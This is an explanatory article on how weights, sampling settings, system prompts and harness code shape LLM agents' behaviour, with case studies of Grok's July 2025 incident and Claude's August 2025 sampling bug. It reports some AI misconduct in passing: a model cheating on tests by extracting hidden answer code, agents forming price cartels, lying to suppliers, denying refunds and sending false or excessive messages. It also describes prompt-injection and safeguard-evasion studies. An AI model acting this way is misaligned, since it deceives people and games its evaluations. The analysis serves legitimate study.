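# Where Control Sits in LLM Agents: Prompts, Sampling Settings, the Surrounding Software and the Model's Weights

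## The parts of an LLM agent and three meanings of control

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in several steps. The model itself only turns text into more text. The surrounding software supplies the text, carries out the actions its output calls for, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers' questions and do research.

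When an agent does something its owner did not want, the owner often cannot tell which part to fix, because changing either the model or the product around it can change the agent's behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same test software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR attributes such cheating partly to the model's tendencies but believes that the prompts in the test software can also change the rate.

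Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows differences between models more clearly. It describes a simulation in which each model runs a vending machine business for a year. In one version, several models compete at the same location. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels, or tried to start them, in all six of its games. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and declined every time, though it still lied to suppliers and refused to give customers their refunds.

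### One refund, step by step

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness. The model is the network together with its weights. The weights are numbers, fixed by training, that the network uses to turn an input text into probabilities for the next token. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and produces. The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is all the software around the model that makes it an agent.

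*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, uses a recurring example of a shop's customer-support agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that order A173 arrived with a cracked screen and asks for a refund.

The harness first builds the context, which is the whole text the model receives in one call. It adds the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), then the conversation so far, the refund policy and the customer's account history. It also adds descriptions of four tools, one each for looking up an order, issuing a refund, issuing a credit and passing the case to a human. The model has no other information about the shop, so if the harness fetches last year's policy by mistake, the model will use it.

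The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example with only four possible tokens, each standing for an action: looking up the order (63.7%), escalating the case (20.2%), asking a clarifying question (14.2%) and denying the request (1.9%). The same principle applies to a real vocabulary, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, though a tool's name usually takes up several of them.

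The decoder then picks one token. If it always picks the most likely token, the agent will look up the order, but if it samples according to the probabilities, the agent will do something else about 36% of the time. Settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, change those odds without changing the model's weights. The chosen token becomes part of the context, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

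Suppose the output names the lookup tool and order A173. This is only text, so nothing has happened yet in the shop's systems. The harness parses the text and recognises a tool call, which is output it treats as a request to act. It may check the format, try again if the text is malformed, or stop and wait for a person's input. Then it runs the tool. The order database returns the price, £80, and the delivery date, which was nine days ago.

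The harness adds this result to the context and calls the model again. In the second round the model may output a call to the refund tool for £80, and in the third a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. This cycle of calling the model, carrying out the action, adding the result and calling again is the agent loop, and the message to the customer ends it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an inside account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a loop that ends the same way. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the context. Because every model has a maximum context length, Codex eventually replaces the older material with a shorter version, a step known as compaction.

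The agent runs an inner loop that produces tokens inside an outer loop that produces actions. An unlucky draw in the inner loop may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in the shop it can send the case to a human who would otherwise never have seen it. Every later round of the outer loop then starts from that action.

### The loop in symbols

Hydari and Iqbal write the same process in a few lines. They number the rounds $r$ and collect everything relevant at the start of a round in a state $S_r$:

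$$S_r = (G,\; C_r,\; M_r,\; \mathsf{Tools}_r,\; E_r)$$

$G$ is the user's goal, $C_r$ the conversation so far, $M_r$ the retrieved material such as the refund policy, $\mathsf{Tools}_r$ the available tools, and $E_r$ the condition of the outside world, including the order database and the clock. One round then runs as follows:

$$Y_r \sim D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r)\big)$$

$$A_r = \mathrm{Parse}(Y_r)$$

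$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r;\, E_r)$$

$$S_{r+1} = \mathrm{Update}(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r)$$

The model, with weights $\theta$, assigns probabilities $P$, and the decoder $D$, with settings $\lambda$, draws an output text $Y$ from them. The harness parses $Y$ into an action $A$, the environment $\mathcal{E}$ responds with an observation $O$, and the harness updates the state. The first line above omits the step in which the harness builds a context from $S_r$. The model receives only this context, and much of an agent's behaviour depends on what the harness includes in it and leaves out.

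Each part of the agent sets different symbols, and different people usually hold them.

| Part | What it sets | In the refund agent | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | $\theta$ | How probable each next token is, given the context | The model developer |
| Decoder settings | $\lambda$ | How often an improbable token gets through | The model developer, or the shop's engineers where the developer lets them |
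| Instructions and retrieved material | Much of the context, including $M$ | The wording of the refund policy | The company that builds the product |
| User's messages | $G$ and part of $C$ | The complaint about the screen | The customer |
| Harness code | The building of the context, $\mathsf{Tools}$, Parse and Update | Which tools the model can call, and what counts as a valid call | The company that builds the product |
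| Tools' systems and access rights | $\mathcal{E}$ | What the payment system does with a request for £80 | The owner of those systems |

Access rights, meaning what an agent's credentials and environment allow it to do, have no separate symbol. They belong in $\mathcal{E}$ because the same refund request succeeds with one credential and returns an error with another.

The last column is approximate. For Codex, OpenAI developed both the model and the harness, and the user controls more than a shop's customer would. According to Bolin, the context begins with a system message, the tool descriptions and a set of instructions. OpenAI's server sets their order and supplies the system message, while the Codex program on the user's computer supplies the other two. The user can replace the instructions by editing a configuration file, and can connect tools from outside providers, whose descriptions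 are then added to the context. An engineer looking for the sentence that caused a behaviour may therefore have to ask several parties.

### Influence, adjustment and limit

People who say that some part "controls" an agent can mean any of three things.

A part has influence if changing it changes what the agent does. Suppose an employee tidying up the shop's policy changes "the agent may refund damaged goods within 30 days" to "the agent should refund damaged goods within 30 days", and refunds rise. The policy text had influence, even though the employee only wanted better prose and had no view on refunds.

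Adjustment further requires that someone can change the part on purpose and get a predictable result. Suppose the shop's engineers notice that identical complaints sometimes lead to a lookup and sometimes to an escalation. They set the decoder to always pick the most likely token. In the toy example, the agent now starts with a lookup every time, as the engineers could have predicted. However, the prediction covers only that step. Hydari and Iqbal warn that a temperature of zero does not guarantee that the whole agent will behave the same way each time, because databases change, tools fail and providers update their models.

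A limit rules out some actions whatever the model outputs. For example, the shop's payment interface might reject any refund above £100, so a call for £5,000 would return an error and no money would be paid. In the notation, a limit is a property of Parse or $\mathcal{E}$ that holds for every possible $Y$. The sentence "never refund more than £100" in the system prompt is not a limit in this sense, however firmly it is worded. It acts on $P$, so it can make a £5,000 refund very improbable, which may be enough for many purposes, but it can't make the refund impossible.

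Codex has both kinds of rule. The harness places a message in the context that describes the sandbox, a restricted environment with set permissions for files and network access. The sandbox itself is separate from that description and applies only to the tool Codex uses to run shell commands. Bolin writes that tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions. A limit therefore covers only the cases it was written for. The shop's £100 cap would not stop two refunds of £100 each, or a credit of £150 through the other tool, unless the rules covered those cases too. This is a reason to follow Hydari and Iqbal's advice to check each action and its arguments before execution, whichever tool it uses.

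A part of an agent can have control in one of the three senses without having it in another. The weights influence nearly everything the refund agent does, yet a shop that rents its model cannot adjust them. The £100 cap limits the agent but may have no observable influence for months, because removing it would change nothing until the model requested a larger refund.

### Changing one part at a time

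Changing one part of an agent while holding everything else in the notation fixed shows what that part does. Under ideal conditions, this test can be exact. Computers generate random numbers with an algorithm, and the same starting value gives the same numbers. Two copies of an agent with the same weights, context, decoder settings and random numbers will therefore pick the same first token, provided the arithmetic also runs identically. They then have the same context for the second token, and so on to the end of the output. If the tools also return the same results, any difference that appears after a change must come from that change.

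Deployed agents can rarely be rerun under identical conditions. A live database can give a different answer on the second run, so Hydari and Iqbal advise testers to work with recorded tool results or snapshots. Variation from the model's servers is harder to remove. A provider typically processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the mix of requests can slightly change the results of the model's calculations. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output builds on that choice. Where testers cannot remove such variation, they have to run the agent many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

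Published comparisons of models tend to control some conditions but not others. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline. The Grok 4.7 assistant sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to an MP's office. The Claude Fable 5.1 assistant told five organisations about a private illness in the family and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. The testers intercepted every outgoing message and simulated the replies, but the assistants read the live web, which the testers could not hold constant. I would not expect a changed web page to account for 187 messages, though it could account for smaller differences.

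The vending machine games have a similar gap, because the environment changed along with the model. Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which were newer than the rivals Opus 5 had faced, and a rival's offers are part of the environment. Still, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, so a lack of opportunity does not explain why it formed no cartels.

Incidents in live products can also serve as tests if the company later establishes what it had changed, though they are usually less tidy than experiments. The evidence is best when engineers undo a single change and the old behaviour returns.

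Even a perfect test of one part has limits, because the parts interact. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, cites an early experiment in which researchers redesigned the interface between a model and a computer, left the model unchanged, and got substantially better results on programming tasks. The survey treats performance as a property of the model and harness together, rather than attributing a percentage of the agent's behaviour to each.

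For example, suppose the shop tries two models with two versions of its refund policy, one strict and one vague. Model A grants improper refunds in 2% of cases under either version, while Model B grants them in 2% of cases under the strict version and 40% under the vague one. Swapping the models makes no difference under the strict policy but changes the rate by 38 percentage points under the vague one. An engineer who had only Model A would correctly conclude that the wording has no effect in their system, and one who had only Model B would correctly conclude that it has a large effect in theirs.

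The cartels may be a case of this kind. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the testers told each model to make more money than the other models, and any report to management received the same noncommittal automated reply. Opus 5 might have colluded less under a different instruction, or with a manager who answered. We can't tell from the six games, because the instruction was the same in all of them.

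## Grok in July 2025: lines of a system prompt that changed a public chatbot

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok on the social network X, where anyone who tags @grok in a thread can get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 some of those replies turned antisemitic. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and sometimes made Nazi references that nobody had asked for. xAI switched the bot off the same day.

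The company explained the failure three days later, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its input. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt and stayed live for 16 hours. According to xAI, the cause was independent of the underlying language model. A fault in the harness had changed the context, while the weights stayed the same.

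### How xAI found the lines

xAI's engineers looked for the responsible text by ablation, which means removing a component and rerunning the system to see what changes. The old instructions came to eleven lines, most of them harmless. One asked for replies in the language of the post, for example, and another banned links. An engineer can replay a thread that produced a hateful reply, first with all eleven lines and then with one missing. If the hateful replies stop, the missing line was necessary for them, at least in that thread and alongside the other ten.

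xAI blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI tied only one effect to a single line: the instruction about tone made Grok stick to the earlier posts in a thread, however unsavoury, when it should have refused. The company attributed the other effects to the three lines together. Grok set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and it reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, including hate speech.

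Other evidence suggests that Grok was prone to copying its users. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million tweets from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. It found that users got past Grok's safety training without elaborate tricks, by having it adopt a persona or mirror their tone. The data cover seven months, so the tendency may not have depended on the three lines, but the tweets alone can't show which prompt Grok had when it wrote them.

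The weak point of xAI's account is that it doesn't give the rate of hateful replies with all eleven lines, or the rate with each one removed. Ablation can also mislead when lines overlap. If two lines are each enough to make Grok copy a thread's tone, removing either one changes nothing, and an engineer who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. xAI mentions "multiple ablations and experiments", which may have included combinations. It also says it deleted the old instructions and simulated the original threads again to confirm the repair. But it rebuilt the surrounding system at the same time, so the public cannot tell how much the deletion achieved alone.

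### Doubts about the explanation

Outsiders first suspected lines other than the ones xAI blamed. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts after an incident in May, when an unauthorised edit made the bot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that a new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, guessed that these lines caused the problem. He later noted in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that the lines xAI blamed were not in the published prompts.

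xAI evidently did not regard the "politically incorrect" line as the cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025) shows that the repaired prompt still contained a version of it, with an added demand for empirical evidence. Still, xAI had made both changes within a few days, and the published lines may have made the old ones more harmful.

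Some commentators doubted that the prompt could have caused this by itself. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, 2025) that a change in training was a more likely explanation. He said that if a single system prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that was like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* (2025) that he was very confident the "politically incorrect" line would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, its ability to do so suggested that safety work was looser at xAI than at other companies.

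All three commented before xAI identified the three prompt lines, and none reported a test. No published experiment appears to have run those lines on another company's model, so nobody outside these companies can say whether ChatGPT or Claude would have behaved the same way.

The best evidence for xAI's account is the reported behavior of its other products. The company says that no other service using a Grok model was affected, and Mowshowitz relays reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally. If the private version ran on the same weights, the weights alone did not produce the hateful posts. But the eleven lines were not the only difference, because private chats also lacked the public threads and the many users trying to provoke the bot.

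I think the lines probably triggered the incident, but the model's training determined how it responded to them. Many people could follow an instruction to be engaging and match the tone of a conversation without praising Hitler. xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model is fair as a description of what the company changed on 7 July, but it doesn't follow that another model would have reacted the same way.

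The New York Times ran a more controlled test of xAI's published prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* (2025). Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt but named the left under the early July prompt.

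By 11 July, xAI's prompt updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, as Musk wanted, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. The prompts had a lot of influence, but xAI could not use them to adjust Grok's politics predictably.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a hidden prompt change from the answers alone. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked a model the same open-ended questions many times under two prompts. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a statistical test checked whether the two sets of answers differed, on average, by more than random reshuffling would produce. In an experiment based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the test flagged all 37 cases with an altered prompt and none of the 13 without one. Such a monitor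 might have caught the July update, although it would not have identified the line responsible.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed a different problem. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Another user's reasoning trace, which Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes, includes the comment that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

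Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt called for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but it began by telling the model that it was "Grok 4 built by xAI". Willison's best guess was that the model linked xAI to Musk, its owner, and so searched for his views. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok 4 ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. A recited prompt may be incomplete, but xAI later gave much the same explanation. It said that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said.

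In this case xAI used the prompt to repair a fault. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that on 13 July xAI wrote in the prompt's published source that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it announced a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Editing a sentence is much faster than retraining a model, so the prompt is an attractive place to fix a fault even when the fault comes from somewhere else.

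The same announcement described a second fault, in which users asked Grok 4 for its surname and it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) records that xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still make Grok search by telling it to. The announcement did not report how often either fault occurred before and after its fix.

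### Why models give the system prompt priority

Special markers in the context show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but developers have to train the model to treat the two parts differently. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues formalised the ranking that most developers now aim for, called the instruction hierarchy. Instructions from the system prompt come first, then those from the user, then text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email. The researchers fine-tuned models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

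Training models to give the system prompt the most weight may have made the Grok incident worse. The old instructions were in that prompt, including one to take its tone from the posts in the thread. By following it, Grok gave the strangers who wrote those posts more influence over its replies, even though their posts rank lowest in the hierarchy.

### How reliably models obey

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured how much priority eight open models give to system prompts. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) and answering in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, but the rate at which models followed the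 system prompt in a conflict ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model.

A model might follow a system instruction simply because it finds JSON easier than prose. To separate this from real priority, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and calculated a difference:

$$\text{SAD} = P(\text{followed} \mid \text{in system prompt}) - P(\text{followed} \mid \text{in user's message})$$

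The opposing instruction is present in both cases. A positive System Authority Delta (SAD) means that a rule has more effect when it is in the system prompt. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored +0.45. Three models had clearly negative scores, the lowest being Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at −0.29, so an operator who moved a rule into Llama's system prompt would have weakened it. Gemma-3-27B, whose input format merges the system prompt into the user's message, scored close to zero, at +0.02.

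The researchers then made Llama obey the system prompt more often without changing the prompt. On four of the conflicts, they added a fixed vector to the numbers passing through one of the network's middle layers, and obedience rose from 13% to 53%. Llama-3.1-8B is small and old, and all the conflicts concerned things like format and wording, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's leading models handle safety rules.

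*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations, including larger commercial ones, on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some scenarios, the system prompt set a rule and the user asked the model to break it, for instance by saying a forbidden word. In others, the user set an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, and a tool returned text with an instruction hidden in it. On average, models kept the system prompt's rule in 84.6% of cases and resisted the hidden instruction in 69.6%. They succeeded more than 96% of the time on comparable tasks without a conflict.

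The type of rule also mattered. Models obeyed a ban on a single tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. A shop that wants its refund agent to stop acting altogether would do better to disconnect the tools than to forbid their use.

The benchmark also measures how much a warning in the system prompt helps. McCauley and colleagues ran the hidden-instruction scenarios with no warning, with a brief note that tool results are untrusted, and with a detailed explanation of the danger. The percentages below give the share of cases in which the model resisted.

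| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0 | 63.7 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 76.2 |

The same one-paragraph warning raised Grok 4.20's score by 58 points but did not change Qwen 3's. It did not change Opus 4.6's score either, because that model resisted every time without it. An engineer who changes models therefore has to measure the warning's effect again.

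Adding instructions does not always raise the score. When system and user instructions conflicted, models followed a plain rule in 78.3% of cases. When the researchers added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, the figure rose to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, it fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A model could fail this last version by keeping the rule but refusing in its own words, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

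A product's system prompt may contain dozens of rules, which can interfere with one another in ways that testing a single rule would miss. For example, a length instruction in Claude Code affected the quality of its coding. Rules can also disappear from the context, as one did before the OpenClaw inbox deletion, and the model's training in the hierarchy doesn't help once a rule is gone.

Companies often use a second model to judge whether the first has followed its instructions, but the judge can get the hierarchy wrong too. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested whether judge models could pick the better of two answers. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's request, the judges tended to prefer the answer that pleased the user and broke the system prompt's rule. On a set of examples with frequent conflicts of this kind, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A company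 that relied on such a judge to check its agent could approve replies that its system prompt forbids.

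## Temperature, top-k and the Claude sampling fault of August 2025

A system prompt changes the probabilities that a model computes for the next token. The decoder uses those probabilities to choose a token, according to a few settings that the developer sends with each request or that the provider has fixed. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the decoder code for some of its Claude models and introduced a fault. It sometimes removed the most likely token before the decoder could pick it, even though the weights and prompts had not changed.

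### Temperature

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, which engineers call a logit. The scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular. The decoder divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and applies a formula called softmax, which produces probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the four possible actions have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13. Looking up the order, which has the score of 2.5, therefore has a probability of 12.18/19.13, or 63.7%. The same calculation gives quite different probabilities at two other temperatures.

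| Next action | Score | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The decoder makes the draw by laying the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generating a pseudo-random number on that line. At temperature 1, a lookup covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and escalation covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects escalation. At temperature 0.5, the lookup's stretch extends to 0.869, so the same draw selects the lookup.

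The order of the four actions is the same in every column. Dividing one probability by another shows why:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

The lookup scores 1.15 points higher than escalation, which makes it 10 times as likely at temperature 0.5, 3.2 times as likely at 1 and 1.8 times as likely at 2. The ratio approaches 1 as the temperature rises but never falls below it. Temperature therefore changes how often the agent takes a lower-ranked option, while the weights and the context determine the ranking. If the harness fetched the wrong refund policy and the model now ranks denial first, a lower temperature will only make the agent deny refunds more consistently.

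A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software switches to greedy decoding at that setting. The decoder then always takes the top-ranked token and draws no random number.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. With $k=2$ at temperature 1, the refund agent keeps only the lookup, which rises to 76%, and escalation, which rises to 24%.

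Top-p sampling goes down the ranking, adding up probabilities until the total reaches $p$. With $p=0.9$, the total is 63.7% after one action, 83.9% after two and 98.1% after three, so the decoder keeps three. Their rescaled probabilities are 64.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%. If the engineers also lower the temperature to 0.5, the first two actions total 95.6%, so the decoder keeps only those two.

The number of tokens that top-p keeps depends on how certain the model is. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), explains that a fixed $k$ doesn't adapt in this way. When the model is nearly certain, a large $k$ lets in tokens that make no sense, and when many tokens are about equally good, a small $k$ arbitrarily excludes some of them.

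With either of these cuts, the agent cannot deny the refund at this step, but only because denial ranks low. The decoder has no rule against denials, so if the context made denial the top-ranked option, it would remain available at any $k$ or $p$.

### Small chances over a long run

An agent makes many such choices in a row. If it has a 95% chance of taking the usual action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at every step of a 30-step run is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. Even at 99% per step, about a quarter of runs would include at least one unusual action.

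The steps in a real run are not independent. An early escalation hands the case to a human and ends the run, while a clarifying question may only delay the same lookup by one step. The 21% is therefore a rough estimate of how often runs take the same route. Runs that take different routes can still end in the same refund.

### The fault in Claude's sampling code

Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. The sampling fault arose on the TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces it to an earlier, smaller problem.

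Claude's decoder uses top-p, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, to keep out nonsensical tokens. Without this cutoff, if such tokens had a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of containing at least one. To apply the cutoff, the decoder has to sort tokens by probability. This is slow because a Claude model runs across tens of chips or more, and each holds only part of the list.

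In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround for that case. The cause was mixed precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively with 32 bits. To make the code run faster, the compiler, which translates it into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits and leave others at 16. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then sometimes produced different results, and that token was dropped from the candidates.

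A simplified example shows how rounding can do this. Suppose one operation, working in 32 bits, calculates the highest probability as 0.4009. The next operation keeps only tokens that are at least that probable, but it uses the 16-bit version of the list, where 0.4009 has been rounded to 0.4004. The most likely token is now below the threshold and is dropped.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision problem. (The postmortem also gives the date as 25 August.) The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround. However, the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens without fully sorting the list. Its designers accepted errors among the least likely tokens, where they should hardly matter. But for certain batch sizes and model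 configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and sometimes left out the most likely token.

In the refund example, losing the top token would leave only the other three actions. At temperature 1, the agent would escalate in 55.6% of cases, ask a question in 39.1% and deny the refund in 5.3%. At temperature zero, it would escalate every time the fault occurred. When the decoder works properly, no temperature, top-k or top-p setting can remove the top-ranked token from the draw.

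The evidence that the fault lay in this code is stronger than xAI's evidence about Grok's prompt. Anthropic's engineers reduced the bug to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor, with no prompt involved. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which also offer Claude, did not have the fault. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The postmortem gives no estimate of how many answers lost a token this way.

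### Why the evaluations missed it

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if the fault dropped the right token, a coding agent might write a faulty line, see the error message and fix it. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would record a success, even though a user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens.

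The fault was also hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong.

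Two unrelated faults added to the confusion. From 5 August, Anthropic's servers sent some Sonnet 4 requests to machines configured for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other fault began on 25 August, when a configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. That error corrupted the probabilities, whereas the top-k bug discarded a token whose probability was correct.

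Anthropic reversed the sampling change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to exact top-k, which its engineers had found was no longer too slow to use, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. The company also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

A business that used Haiku 3.5 in its own agent could have done little about this, because it could not restore a token that Anthropic's decoder had already discarded. Its engineers might have spent days rewriting a system prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

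### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical runs

With greedy decoding, the same input should always give the same output. It often doesn't, because computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the result. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

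Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to the order of the additions, which depends on how many requests share a batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which no individual customer can know or control. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which might finish in a different order each time, but the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time.

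To measure the effect, they gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They let each answer run to 1,000 tokens and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The rest of the variation came from later splits of the same kind.

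The lab then replaced the relevant operations with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a server took 42 seconds with an improved version of this method and 26 seconds without it. Later that year, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% after building the method into SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang also lets users fix the random numbers for each request, so runs at higher temperatures can also repeat exactly.

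Anyone who runs an open model on their own servers can therefore reproduce its output exactly if they accept the lower speed. In an agent, this applies only to the model's part of the run, and the tools may still return different results.

### Temperature and coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between identical runs. It tested several models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, running each combination ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it. For Qwen3-32B in one of the harnesses, the spread was 0.7% at temperature 0.6 and 1.2% at zero.

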